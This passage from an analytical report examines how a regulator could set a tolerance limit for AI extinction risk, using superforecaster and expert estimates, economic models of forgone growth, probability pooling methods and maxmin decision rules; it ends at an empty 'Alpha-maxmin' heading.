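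| Russell's nuclear comparison | Failure of a plant | 1 in 10 million | 0.00078% |
| Russell's proposed limit | Extinction | 1 in 100 million | 0.000078% |

HSE's limit for the public is slightly stricter than the regulator's 1%, and it also falls between the two groups' estimates. Every other limit in the table is above both estimates or below both.

The conversion assumes the risk is the same every year. The tournament's participants thought it varied from year to year, so the yearly versions of their estimates are averages, not forecasts for any particular year.

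### What AI companies and lawmakers have set

AI companies publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will identify and control dangers from their most advanced systems. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of them against standards drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One standard was that a company should state the maximum risk it will accept, as a probability and severity of harm. Every company scored below 25% on defining its tolerance for risk. Their thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition.

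Even when a company states no limit, its choice of safety measures implies how much risk it finds acceptable, as Stelling and colleagues point out. But outsiders cannot easily examine an unstated limit or notice when the company relaxes it.

Neither the European Union's Code of Practice nor California's SB-53 sets a maximum probability of extinction. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing the Code, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria. SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. A company with a vague framework would have little to violate, and Stelling and colleagues say it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation.

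Russell has asked governments to go further and "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", according to NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*. That would allow one limit for extinction and another for, say, an accident that killed 50 people. Regulators have few existing limits on extinction risk to choose from other than Russell's.

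### A model with two options

The five decision rules require losses as well as probabilities. In the simplest model, the regulator either lets the work go ahead (proceeds) or stops it (holds). Extinction causes a loss of *L*, which is 100 units. Holding causes a loss of *C*, which covers the medical advances, economic growth and everything else that people lose by going without more advanced AI. In the base case, holding removes the risk entirely.

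| Option | Cost if the AI would cause extinction | Cost if it would not | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 0 | 100*p* |
| Hold | *C* | *C* | *C* |

The expected loss from proceeding is *pL*, the probability of extinction multiplied by the loss it would cause. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) does the same calculation in lives. Reducing the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, he notes, would save more than eight million lives in expectation, which is 0.1% of the world's population.

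Proceeding is the better option when *pL* is less than *C*, or in other words when *p* is less than *C*/*L*. The tolerance limit is therefore

*T* = *C*/*L*.

At a limit of 1%, *C* is 1 unit. The expected cost of proceeding is then 0.38 units on the superforecasters' estimate and 3 units on the experts', compared with 1 unit for holding. Setting *L* at 100 doesn't affect the comparison, because the limit depends only on the ratio of *C* to *L*.

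Anyone who sets a limit is therefore, in effect, judging how bad holding would be compared with extinction. The regulator judges that losing the benefits of more advanced AI would be a hundredth as bad as extinction. On the same reading, HSE's public limit would imply a loss of 0.78 units from holding. Russell's limit would imply a loss of 0.000078 units, which means that giving up advanced AI for the rest of the century would be less than a millionth as bad as extinction.

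A cost of 1 unit is easier to judge in dollars. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) uses a standard figure of $10 million for the value of a statistical life, which economists calculate from what people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per person. The right limit would then be 1% if holding back cost each person $100,000, 0.38% if it cost $38,000, and 3% if it cost $300,000. The disagreement between superforecasters and experts therefore matters to someone who reasons this way only if holding back costs between $38,000 and $300,000 per person.

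These sums count only the value that people place on their own lives. Adding the loss of future generations would increase *L* and, if *C* stayed the same, lower the limit. But $10 million may be too high a price for a life. Jones also notes that society "spent" about 4% of a year's output on the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was 0.3%. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk would be worth only about 13% of a year's output, and the limit for any given cost of holding back would be roughly eight times as high. However, people may have been willing to spend much more in the pandemic than they did.

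### How much risk faster growth could justify

Jones's earlier paper estimates what society would give up by not adopting advanced AI. In his main model, without the AI, growth is 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Adopting it raises growth to 10% but carries a one-time risk that everyone dies immediately. He calculates the break-even risk, below which adoption is the better choice. In some versions, the AI also halves the ordinary death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. In others, it immediately makes consumption infinite.

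The results depend on risk aversion, a number that measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When it is 1, every doubling of consumption improves a person's life by the same amount, without limit. When it is 2 or 3, the benefits shrink so fast that there is a ceiling on how good life can be.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
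|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The second row shows how the model works. With risk aversion of 2, Jones's formula gives a value of 325 to a future with ordinary growth and about 342 to one with 10% growth. Holding back therefore gives up about 17, while extinction loses all 342, and 17 divided by 342 is 4.9%. This is the regulator's formula, *C*/*L*, with Jones's estimates filled in. Even infinite consumption would raise the value of the future only to 350, because people who are already well off are close to the maximum.

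Longer lives have a much larger effect, because people who already live well gain little from more consumption but a great deal from more years of life. If the AI also halves the death rate, the future is worth about 458, so holding back forgoes 133 and the break-even risk rises to 29%. In effect, the model counts the people the AI kills and the people it saves on the same scale.

In Jones's model, giving the distant future more weight reduces the acceptable risk only if AI does not lengthen lives. With infinite consumption and risk aversion of 3, the extra weight lowers the break-even risk from 2.6% to 0.9%. If the AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the break-even risk from 27% to 91%, because so many future people would benefit from longer lives.

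Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a more cautious conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They model several ways AI might take control from humanity, and ask how much risk a planner acting for everyone's benefit would accept for faster growth. They find that the planner may prefer not to develop the AI at all if the risk of extinction cannot be reduced to zero. As in Jones's model, this caution depends on a limit to how good life can be. Without that limit, the gains from success could outweigh the loss of humanity's future.

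Jones presents his figures as illustrations and does not claim to know the right limit. If AI brings faster growth but not longer lives, his break-even risk is 4.9% when risk aversion is 2 and 1.9% when it is 3, both more lenient than the regulator's 1%. That comparison probably overstates how strict the regulator is, because in the model, society either adopts the AI or forgoes its benefits forever. A regulator could wait a few years while researchers made AI safer, and society would lose only the benefits of having it sooner. That smaller loss means a smaller *C* and therefore a lower limit. Jones notes that waiting may be best while the risk can still fall.

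### Limits as duties

Many people would object to treating a limit as a ratio of costs, because they think a limit marks the point beyond which nobody may endanger others without their consent, however large the benefits. For example, a drug company may not test a dangerous medicine on people who haven't agreed to take part, even if the results would be extremely useful. Russell seems to think about AI this way. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he calls for "absolute non-negotiable preconditions" for releasing an AI system and compares them to the safety requirements an aeroplane must meet before it can carry passengers.

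British practice has elements of both views. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, an account of HSE's thinking, accepts that safety must in some way be balanced against the benefits people would give up for it, and that society may also want to control risks it considers unfair. HSE's middle region, where firms weigh the cost of more protection, fits the first idea. Its stricter limit for the public fits the second, because a bystander's death is not a greater loss than a worker's.

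A duty not to endanger people doesn't determine a specific risk limit, which is a problem for the objection. If people had a right to face no risk from others, the limit would be zero and nobody could drive a car. If the limit is above zero, it is hard to justify choosing 1% over 0.5% without asking what people would give up under the stricter limit. In any single decision, a person who applies a 1% limit out of duty also makes the same choice as one who thinks that *C*/*L* is 1%.

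If advanced AI turned out to offer twice the expected benefits, the cost of holding back would rise from 1 unit to 2. Someone who saw the limit as a ratio of costs would then raise it to 2%, while someone who saw it as a duty would leave it at 1%. The second person would also keep the 1% limit despite Jones's result that halving the death rate could justify a risk of more than 25%. This person believes that the chance to save some people doesn't entitle anyone to endanger the rest without their consent. The formula *T* = *C*/*L* can therefore reproduce this person's choices only if *C* stays fixed at 1 unit, whatever the true cost of holding back.

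A regulator who sees the limit as a duty must still decide which estimate has to be below it. Russell would put the burden of proof on developers. In Koch's account, they would have to show, before releasing an AI, that the risk of losing control of it was below a set threshold. On that approach, a developer could not go ahead on the superforecasters' 0.38% alone, but would also have to show that the experts' 3% was wrong.

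## Expected utility: combine the estimates into one probability

A regulator who follows expected utility can decide without proving either group wrong. They combine the two estimates into one probability, *p*, and let the work go ahead if *p* is below the limit, *T*. The cut-off, the value of *T* above which the regulator proceeds, is therefore *p*.

In *Decision Theory*, Steele and Stefánsson call expected utility the orthodox theory of how to choose under uncertainty. They treat it as a minimal account of rationality that leaves open what it is reasonable to believe. The regulator needs a single probability, so it has to work out what that should be. A simple average of the two estimates is 1.69%, and another common way of averaging gives 1.07%. Both are above the limit, the second only slightly, and both would fall below it if the regulator gave the superforecasters' estimate enough weight.

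### The case for a single probability

The best argument for using one probability starts from Savage's sure-thing principle, which few people dispute. Savage illustrated it with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and believes that the next presidential election matters to the decision. The businessman decides that he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Republican would win. He should therefore buy, even though he does not know who will win.

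For some limits, the principle is enough to decide. With a limit of 5%, the regulator would let the work proceed whether the superforecasters or the experts were right, so it should let the work proceed. With a limit of 0.1%, it would hold in either case. The principle doesn't settle the decision at 1%, because the regulator would let the work proceed if the superforecasters were right and hold if the experts were.

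Savage's axioms extend the idea to such cases. According to *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Baccelli and Hartmann, 2023), Savage stated the sure-thing principle only informally and used it to motivate two of the axioms. One of these requires a person comparing two options to ignore any circumstances in which both have the same result. Most people at Ellsberg's urn broke this axiom by changing their preference when both bets gained the same prize on yellow. The axiom matters because it lets a person assess each possible circumstance separately and then add up the results, as an expected payoff does.

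The other axioms ensure the regulator has a definite probability to put into the sum. One of them requires the regulator to be able to rank any two options, including imaginary ones. Suppose the regulator could remove either the threat of extinction from AI or the threat of extinction from an asteroid that has a 2% chance of hitting the Earth. A regulator who would rather remove the asteroid must think extinction from AI is less likely than 2%. The regulator can imagine asteroids with lower and lower chances of hitting the Earth until it has no preference about which threat to remove. If that happens at 1.2%, the regulator's probability of extinction from AI is 1.2%.

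Someone who takes the whole range from 0.38% to 3% seriously may find no such point. They might prefer to remove the asteroid if its probability is 4% and the AI if the asteroid's probability is 0.2%, but be unable to choose in between. The axioms rule this out without showing why it is wrong. Savage wrote in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972) that if he were redoing that part of the book, he would add less formal arguments to the one from axioms.

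One informal argument for combining the estimates is that a regulator who acts on the higher estimate alone ignores information. The regulator would make the same decision if the superforecasters' median were 0.0001% instead of 0.38%, or if a thousand more superforecasters agreed with it. That seems wasteful, since the regulator consulted the superforecasters because they might know something. Acting on the lower estimate alone is just as wasteful. A change in either group's estimate changes the combined probability, unless the regulator gives that group no weight.

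### Two ways to average

The simplest method is linear pooling, which is a weighted average of the probabilities. If *w* is the weight on the experts' estimate, the combined probability is

*p* = *w* × 3% + (1 − *w*) × 0.38%.

Equal weights give 1.69%, so the expected loss from proceeding is 1.69 units and the regulator holds. The combined probability is 1% when the experts' weight, *w*, is 0.62/2.62, or about 0.237, and the regulator proceeds only if *w* is lower than that.

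This threshold is well below a half because wrongly proceeding loses more than wrongly holding. If the superforecasters are right, holding gives up 1 unit to avoid an expected loss of 0.38, a net loss of 0.62 units. If the experts are right, proceeding keeps that 1 unit but has an expected loss of 3, a net loss of 2 units. Proceeding is therefore justified only if the regulator considers the superforecasters more than three times as credible as the experts.

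Linear pooling follows from the ordinary rules of probability if *w* is the regulator's probability that the experts' estimate is the right one to use. That is a strong justification, but the formula also gives the higher estimate great influence. An equal average of two probabilities is at least half the larger one, so if the superforecasters had put the risk at zero, the average would still have been 1.5%. With equal weights and a limit of 1%, the regulator would not have proceeded whatever the superforecasters estimated. The complaint about wasted information is therefore weaker than it first seems, at least for this regulator.

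Geometric pooling takes the geometric mean of the odds, which gives the lower estimate more influence than a simple average would. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The superforecasters' odds of extinction are about 1 to 262 and the experts' are about 1 to 32. Multiplying the two and taking the square root gives odds of about 1 to 92, or a probability of 1.07%. This is higher than the superforecasters' estimate and lower than the experts' by the same factor, about 2.8.

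To use unequal weights, the regulator averages the logarithms of the odds. The table compares the two methods.

| Weight on the experts | Linear pooling | Geometric pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.90% | 0.58% |
| 0.4 | 1.43% | 0.87% |
| 0.5 | 1.69% | 1.07% |
| 0.6 | 1.95% | 1.32% |
| 0.8 | 2.48% | 1.99% |

With geometric pooling, the regulator proceeds if the experts' weight is below about 0.465. If the weight is between 0.237 and 0.465, the decision depends on the pooling method. At 0.4, for instance, the regulator would hold with linear pooling and proceed with geometric pooling.

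With geometric pooling, the regulator gets the same result whether it pools the estimates before or after updating on news. If the news leads both groups to multiply their odds of extinction by ten, the pooled odds also rise tenfold. With equal-weight linear pooling, the same news gives 14.7% if the regulator pools first and 13.6% if it updates first. The experts thought such news more likely, so the regulator can remove this difference by raising their weight to 0.55 after the news. Linear pooling is therefore consistent only if the weights change as evidence arrives.

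A more serious weakness of geometric pooling is that one very low estimate can dominate the result. If one forecaster says zero, the pooled probability is zero, whatever everyone else thinks. If nine people put the risk at 3% and a tenth puts it at one in a trillion, linear pooling gives 2.7%, but geometric pooling gives less than 0.3%. The tournament's answers included seven zeros and some estimates almost as small, so pooling them all geometrically would give a lot of influence to people who may only have meant "very unlikely".

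The choice between the methods depends partly on why the groups disagree. If one group understands the danger and the other doesn't, but the regulator can't tell which is which, there is a real chance that the risk is 3%, and linear pooling is correct. If both groups have made a rough estimate of the same quantity, and each estimate is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low, the geometric figure is a natural best guess. But the regulator would still be unsure of the true risk, and the average of the possible values would be higher than that best guess, because tripling a small probability adds more to an average than dividing it by three subtracts. Linear pooling is therefore easier to defend for a decision about expected losses.

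### The mean and the median

The 1.69% is the mean of two medians, which is hard to justify under expected utility theory. The two groups were averaged because either might be right, but any one of the 29 AI experts might also be right. If the regulator thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, the probability of extinction based on the experts alone is the mean of their 29 answers. The median can be quite different from that mean, because it would stay the same if the most worried expert's answer rose from 10% to 90%.

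If 87 of the 88 superforecasters had said 0.38% and one had said 55%, their median would still be 0.38%, but that one estimate would have raised their mean to just over 1%, above the regulator's limit.

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer on extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5%, while the mean was 16.2%, more than three times as high. If the same ratio held among the tournament's experts, their mean would be nearly 10%. Averaging that equally with the superforecasters' 0.38% would give about 5%. The regulator could then proceed only if it gave the experts a weight below about 7%. This is a rough illustration, since the survey covered a broader event and different people. It also leaves out any similar rise in the superforecasters' figure, which would increase the combined probability further.

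The median has practical advantages, though. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, used medians in their experiments so that a few outliers could not affect the results. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on questions with known answers, the median of the tournament participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation, which is about the difference between an average forecaster and one in the top sixth.

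Both the mean and the median can mishandle an extreme answer. A regulator who uses the mean takes a careless 90% at face value, while one who uses the median gives a carefully argued 90% no more influence than a 4%. In principle, the regulator should take a mean that gives less weight to people who seem unreliable, but that requires a way to judge reliability.

### Using track records to set the weights

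The forecasting records of superforecasters and experts so far give the regulator little reason to trust one group more than the other. The two groups were almost equally accurate on the 38 short-run questions with known answers, which covered climate technology and weapons as well as AI. The scores of the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

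These results support roughly equal weights, but the results on the AI questions support giving the experts more weight. The table shows the probability each group gave to the outcomes that occurred.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematical problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
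| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A Bayesian would give more weight to the group that had thought these outcomes more probable. Suppose the regulator began with equal weights and treated the four results as a single observation, using each group's average probability. The experts thought the observation about 2.5 times as likely as the superforecasters did, so their weight would rise to about 0.72 and the linear pool to 2.26%. If the regulator treated the results as four independent observations, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1, raising the experts' weight above 0.98 and the pool to almost 3%. The results are certainly not independent, since rapid progress in AI would help to explain all four, but treating them as a single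 observation may be too cautious.

Both calculations assume that the group that better forecast AI progress also better estimated extinction risk, which is doubtful. Someone could underestimate how soon AI would win a mathematics medal and still be right that it is very unlikely to kill everyone. The Forecasting Research Institute reports no significant correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their long-run risk estimates, which does not support the assumption.

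Another reason for caution is that the experts' better results on AI could partly reflect a general tendency to expect fast progress in their own subject. In both AI and climate technology, experts expected faster progress than superforecasters, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also overestimated the capture of carbon dioxide from the air by more than the superforecasters did.

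Individual participants in both groups also failed to beat the simple methods of predicting no change and extending the current trend. These methods did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Anyone who checks a forecast of no extinction will likewise find it correct so far, because extinction would leave nobody to check it. Success on this kind of question is therefore weak evidence about the risk.

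More evidence will come from a tournament question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AI with broad abilities comparable to a human's) exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the experts at 9%. If he affirms this, a Bayesian who began with equal weights would raise the experts' weight to 0.9. If he doesn't, their weight would fall only to 0.48, because both groups thought this outcome more likely. Like the benchmark results, this would be evidence about the speed of AI progress and only indirectly about extinction.

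The track record is therefore too weak to determine the weights, but it is still relevant to the regulator's decision. Under linear pooling, the regulator can proceed only if it gives the experts a weight below 0.237. The two groups were equally accurate overall, which doesn't support a weight that low, and the AI results suggest a higher one.

### Rewarding people for predicting one another

Weights could also come from reciprocal scoring, which the tournament used to reward forecasts whose accuracy nobody will know for decades. In the basic version, organisers divide forecasters with good records into separate teams and ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. The hope is that people who expect the other team to think carefully will do best by thinking carefully themselves.

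In their 2021 paper, Karger and colleagues explain the incentive with three imaginary forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer. They could all put in no effort and say zero, do a quick search and say 100 million, or build a serious model and say 500 million. Once all three settle on any of these answers, none can gain by changing it, so the prize alone doesn't guarantee careful work. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one forecaster always works hard, and everyone expects careful people to reach the same answer, their best strategy is to work hard too.

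The researchers tested reciprocal scoring on ten questions whose answers would be known within weeks, on subjects such as Covid-19, the weather and oil prices. They assigned 1,284 people at random to three groups. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for getting close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third, a control group, only by lottery. On the main measure of error, where a lower score is better, the median was −0.53 for people rewarded for accuracy, −0.52 for those rewarded for matching the panel and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which took account of how uncertain people said they were, those rewarded for matching the panel did slightly worse than those rewarded for accuracy, but better than the control group.

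This is good evidence that people can forecast well by trying to predict what accurate forecasters will say. The superforecasters in the experiment had a median error score of −0.87, better than any other group, so their forecasts were a good target. For extinction from AI, nobody knows whether superforecasters' forecasts are accurate. The tournament also gives reason to doubt that careful people will reach the same answer, since its two groups discussed the question for months and still disagreed by a factor of eight.

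If the regulator did use reciprocal scores to choose whom to trust, the decision would probably change. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who were better at predicting others' views gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for AI extinction by 2100, less than a quarter of the 0.38% median for all superforecasters. The best-scoring fifth of experts also had a median below 0.38%. Both groups' medians are under the 1% limit, so the regulator would proceed however it weighted them.

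That would be a bold conclusion to draw from about six people, a fifth of the 29 AI experts. The scores may also reflect familiarity with other forecasters more than insight into AI. Superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers, while both groups predicted the experts' answers about equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts, so they may have already known their colleagues' opinions.

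People with unusual views also score worse if they assume that others agree with them. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other participants' long-run forecasts. They would therefore have scored badly even if they were right about the danger. So would someone who alone believed that the risk was zero and expected others to agree.

Another problem arises when only a few people know a useful fact, because a forecaster who expects the other team not to know it has a reason to leave it out when predicting that team's answer. The 2021 paper addresses this by using large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that they all miss it is about 0.5%. But superforecasters could hear every fact the AI experts know and still misjudge its importance. An expert who understood the danger would then win the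 prize by predicting the superforecasters' mistake.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, who invented the method, call measures of this type a "silver standard" in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), to be used warily as imperfect proxies for the gold standard of checking forecasts against events. They would trust such a measure only where it has been shown to reduce noise or bias in the forecasts, or to help predict things that researchers can observe. Since nobody has shown this for forecasts that run to 2100, reciprocal scores may justify trusting the superforecasters a little more, but not disregarding the experts.

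### Are the weights arbitrary?

Without good evidence for particular weights, the natural choice is to make them equal. This applies the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to alternatives when there is no reason to favour any of them. *On rereading Savage* (2021) notes that the economist John Maynard Keynes still relied on the principle in 1921, when he tried to give probability an objective, logical basis. Savage's approach does not need it, because he derives a person's probabilities from that person's own preferences.

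The principle's answer depends on how the regulator counts the alternatives. If the two groups count equally, the experts get a weight of 0.5 and the linear pool is 1.69%. If the 117 people who answered count equally, the 29 experts get a combined weight of 0.248, and the pool falls to 1.03% when each group's median is used for all its members' answers. Six more superforecasters would have taken it below 1% and reversed the decision, even though adding them would have given the regulator almost no new information about AI. It isn't obvious whether to count groups or people, and the theory has no rule for choosing between them.

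Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, has a more general objection. He regards an expected utility analysis as an argument by analogy, which compares a real decision to a gambler's choice in a pure game of chance. The analogy is sometimes convincing, but other arguments can be better. It is convincing for an insurer with records of thousands of house fires, but much less so for the regulator, whose 1.69% is an average of two groups' opinions about an unprecedented event.

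Combining the estimates also cannot correct an error that both groups share. Rodriguez and Harris quote Karger as saying that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low. If both groups' estimates were double the correct values, the corrected, equally weighted average would be about 0.85% and the regulator would proceed.

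Defenders of expected utility reply that the other rules also weight the estimates, but less openly. A person who decides by the 3% estimate alone acts as if the experts had a weight of 1. In alpha-maxmin, alpha works much like a weight. A regulator who holds, for whatever reason, makes the same choice as someone who uses linear pooling and gives the experts a weight above 0.237. Defenders think it is better to state the weight so that other people can challenge it.

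The reply is convincing as a demand for openness, but it does not show that the regulator must have a weight. In a single choice between two options, some weight will always match the decision. Across several choices, there may be no weight that matches them all, just as no single probability of drawing black could explain most people's bets on Ellsberg's urn. Those people were responding to how little they knew about the odds, which a single probability leaves out, rather than hiding their probabilities.

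Still, the regulator can use the rule without knowing the exact weight. With linear pooling and a 1% limit, weights of 0.3 and 0.9 on the experts' estimate lead to the same decision. The regulator only has to judge whether the superforecasters' estimate is more than about three times as credible as the experts', and the tournament's results so far give little reason to think so.

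## Maxmin and alpha-maxmin: give weight to the worst estimate

A regulator who would rather not judge how credible each group is can use maxmin, which picks the option whose lowest expected payoff over the admissible range is highest. In the base case, this means holding unless the limit is above 3%, the experts' estimate. Alpha-maxmin is a milder rule that also gives some weight to each option's best expected payoff.

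### The worst outcome and the worst estimate

Maximin, an older and cruder rule with almost the same name, ranks options by their worst possible outcome, however unlikely that is. Decision theorists associate it with the statistician Abraham Wald. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. With option A, you either receive $100 or get shot, and with option B, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Maximin favours B, which seems right if you know nothing about the chances. But if you knew that A carried a one in ten million chance of getting shot, and that B almost always led to the slap, you might well choose A.

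The worst outcome of proceeding is extinction, a loss of 100 units, and the worst outcome of holding is a loss of *C*. A regulator who followed maximin would therefore hold whenever *C* was below 100, a cut-off of 100%, whether the forecasters put the risk at 3% or at one in a trillion.

The verdict is also fragile. If holding left even a one-in-a-trillion chance that AI would cause extinction, its worst outcome would be extinction plus the loss from holding back, or 101 units at a limit of 1%. The regulator would then have to proceed, but such a small chance should not reverse the decision.

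In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) proposed the rule this report calls maxmin. It uses the worst probability in the range rather than the worst outcome, so the loss from proceeding is 3 units instead of 100. The two rules coincide only when the range includes every possible probability, as Troffaes (2018) notes in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*. Wald was writing about statisticians who didn't know which probabilities applied to their problem, and Gilboa and Schmeidler see their result as support for his criterion in that setting.

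### The axioms behind maxmin

Gilboa and Schmeidler listed conditions on a person's preferences and proved that anyone who meets them chooses as maxmin requires, as Savage had done for expected utility. Most of the conditions are familiar. For example, the person can rank any two options, and never ranks one lower than another if it is at least as good in every circumstance. Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion, illustrates the two distinctive conditions.

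The first is certainty independence. Suppose a player prefers a bet on red to a bet on black. Now suppose a coin toss will decide whether the player gets the chosen bet or a fixed sum of money, which is the same for both bets. Certainty independence requires that the player still prefer red.

Expected utility also requires the player to keep to red when the other side of the coin is another bet, such as one on yellow. But adding a bet on yellow changes what the player knows about the odds. With black and yellow on the two sides, the chance of winning is exactly one third, while with red and yellow it could be anything from one sixth to a half. A player who dislikes unknown odds now has a reason to switch to black, and Gilboa and Schmeidler's weaker axiom allows it.

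The second condition, uncertainty aversion, is that if a player is indifferent between two options, a mixture of them must be at least as good as either. Someone who is indifferent between betting on black and yellow should be happy to hedge by letting a coin choose the colour, because the chance of winning is then one third whatever the urn contains.

People who meet all the conditions behave as if they had a set of probabilities and judged each option by its lowest expected payoff over that set. If the set contains only one probability, they follow expected utility. The theorem gives limited support to the regulator's use of maxmin, because the set comes from the person's own preferences, and the conditions don't require someone who has read two estimates to use them as the ends of the set.

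*Objective and Subjective Rationality* suggests how maxmin might fit with what the regulator can say for certain. It calls a choice objectively rational if its expected payoff is at least as high as the alternative's under every probability in the set, and subjectively rational if its lowest expected payoff is at least as high as the alternative's lowest. Proceeding is objectively rational with a limit of 5%, and holding is with a limit of 0.1%. With a limit of 1%, neither is objectively rational, so the estimates alone don't settle the choice, but maxmin does.

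### A cut-off of 3%

The worst expected loss from proceeding is 3 units, and the loss from holding is *C*. The regulator therefore proceeds only if *C* is above 3 units, which makes the cut-off 3%. At a limit of 1%, the regulator holds whether the superforecasters' estimate is 0.0001% or 2.9%.

A single higher estimate raises the cut-off. If the regulator admitted the concerned group's 20% estimate from the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up project (which was about existential catastrophe, not just extinction), the cut-off would rise to 20%. If it admitted every AI expert's answer from the tournament, the cut-off would be close to 100%, and maxmin would be almost the same as Wald's maximin. Consulting more people can raise the cut-off but never lower it. Anyone who wanted to stop the work and knew that the regulator used maxmin on individual answers could submit a very high number.

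Using each group's median prevents this, because one person can hardly move a median. But the regulator is then no longer using the worst available estimate, and maxmin doesn't justify that compromise.

Gardiner's answer is to consider only credible threats. Someone then has to decide which estimates are credible, a kind of judgement that maxmin seemed to avoid. Expected utility allows the regulator to give a doubtful estimate a small weight, whereas under maxmin the regulator must either exclude a high estimate or let it determine the decision.

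### When the loss cannot be undone

The case for caution is strongest when a mistake would be permanent. If the regulator holds the work back and the experts turn out to be wrong, the work can start later, but extinction caused by proceeding could not be undone. A gambler who makes many small bets can expect gains and losses to even out. The regulator can't rely on this, because extinction would leave no later decisions to offset the loss.

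This argument doesn't by itself justify ignoring the lower estimate, as maxmin does. The permanence of extinction is a reason to make *L* larger, and the chance to start later is a reason to make *C* smaller. Both changes lower the limit, so they also make a regulator who follows expected utility more cautious.

According to Sunstein, the philosopher John Rawls thought maximin made sense when three conditions held together: the probabilities are unknown or extremely uncertain, the person cares very little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could have outcomes that are hard to accept. Gardiner later applied this reasoning to environmental policy. Advanced AI may well meet the first and third conditions. The second is doubtful, because Sunstein expects that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean giving up extraordinary gains in money, health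 and safety.

Sunstein also considers the objection that the argument is trivial, because people need no special rule to justify avoiding a possible catastrophe when doing so costs almost nothing. In the regulator's case, if holding cost only 0.1 units, the limit would be 0.1% and both groups' estimates would be above it, so either would justify holding. Maxmin leads to a different decision from an equally weighted average of the two estimates only if holding costs between 1.69 and 3 units. At Jones's value of $10 million for a life, that is between $169,000 and $300,000 per person, which few people would call a small sacrifice. So Rawls's second condition fails in the cases where the regulator would need maxmin to justify holding.

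Economists had a different objection to Rawls, that only someone infinitely averse to risk would choose by the worst case. In Sunstein's example, a person turns down a 99.9999% chance of great wealth because of a 0.0001% chance of a terrible outcome, and instead accepts a 60% chance of a very bad outcome. He thinks the objection does not apply when nobody knows the probabilities, but has some force under what he calls bounded uncertainty, where people know only that a probability lies within a range.

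The regulator faces bounded uncertainty, but the complaint is a much stronger objection to maximin than to maxmin. In one of Sunstein's examples, the probability of a terrible outcome is between 0.02% and 0.05%. If that were the range for AI, the worst expected loss from proceeding would be 0.05 units, so a regulator with a 1% limit would proceed under maxmin.

Sunstein's more serious objection is that caution has dangers of its own. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he calls a strong duty of precaution "literally paralyzing" because every step, including inaction, creates some risk. In *Maximin* (2020), he describes the maximin rule as generally a terrible idea for regulatory policy because it is likely to reduce well-being, though he allows for exceptions.

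A regulator can answer part of this by counting the dangers of inaction as losses from holding, but they then need a range of estimates for those dangers too. Suppose some forecasters believed that, without advanced AI, there was up to a 2.5% chance of extinction in a pandemic that AI would have prevented. The worst expected loss from holding would rise to about 3.5 units, more than the 3 units from proceeding, so a regulator following maxmin would proceed. One high estimate of risk can therefore change the decision in either direction.

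### Alpha-maxmin

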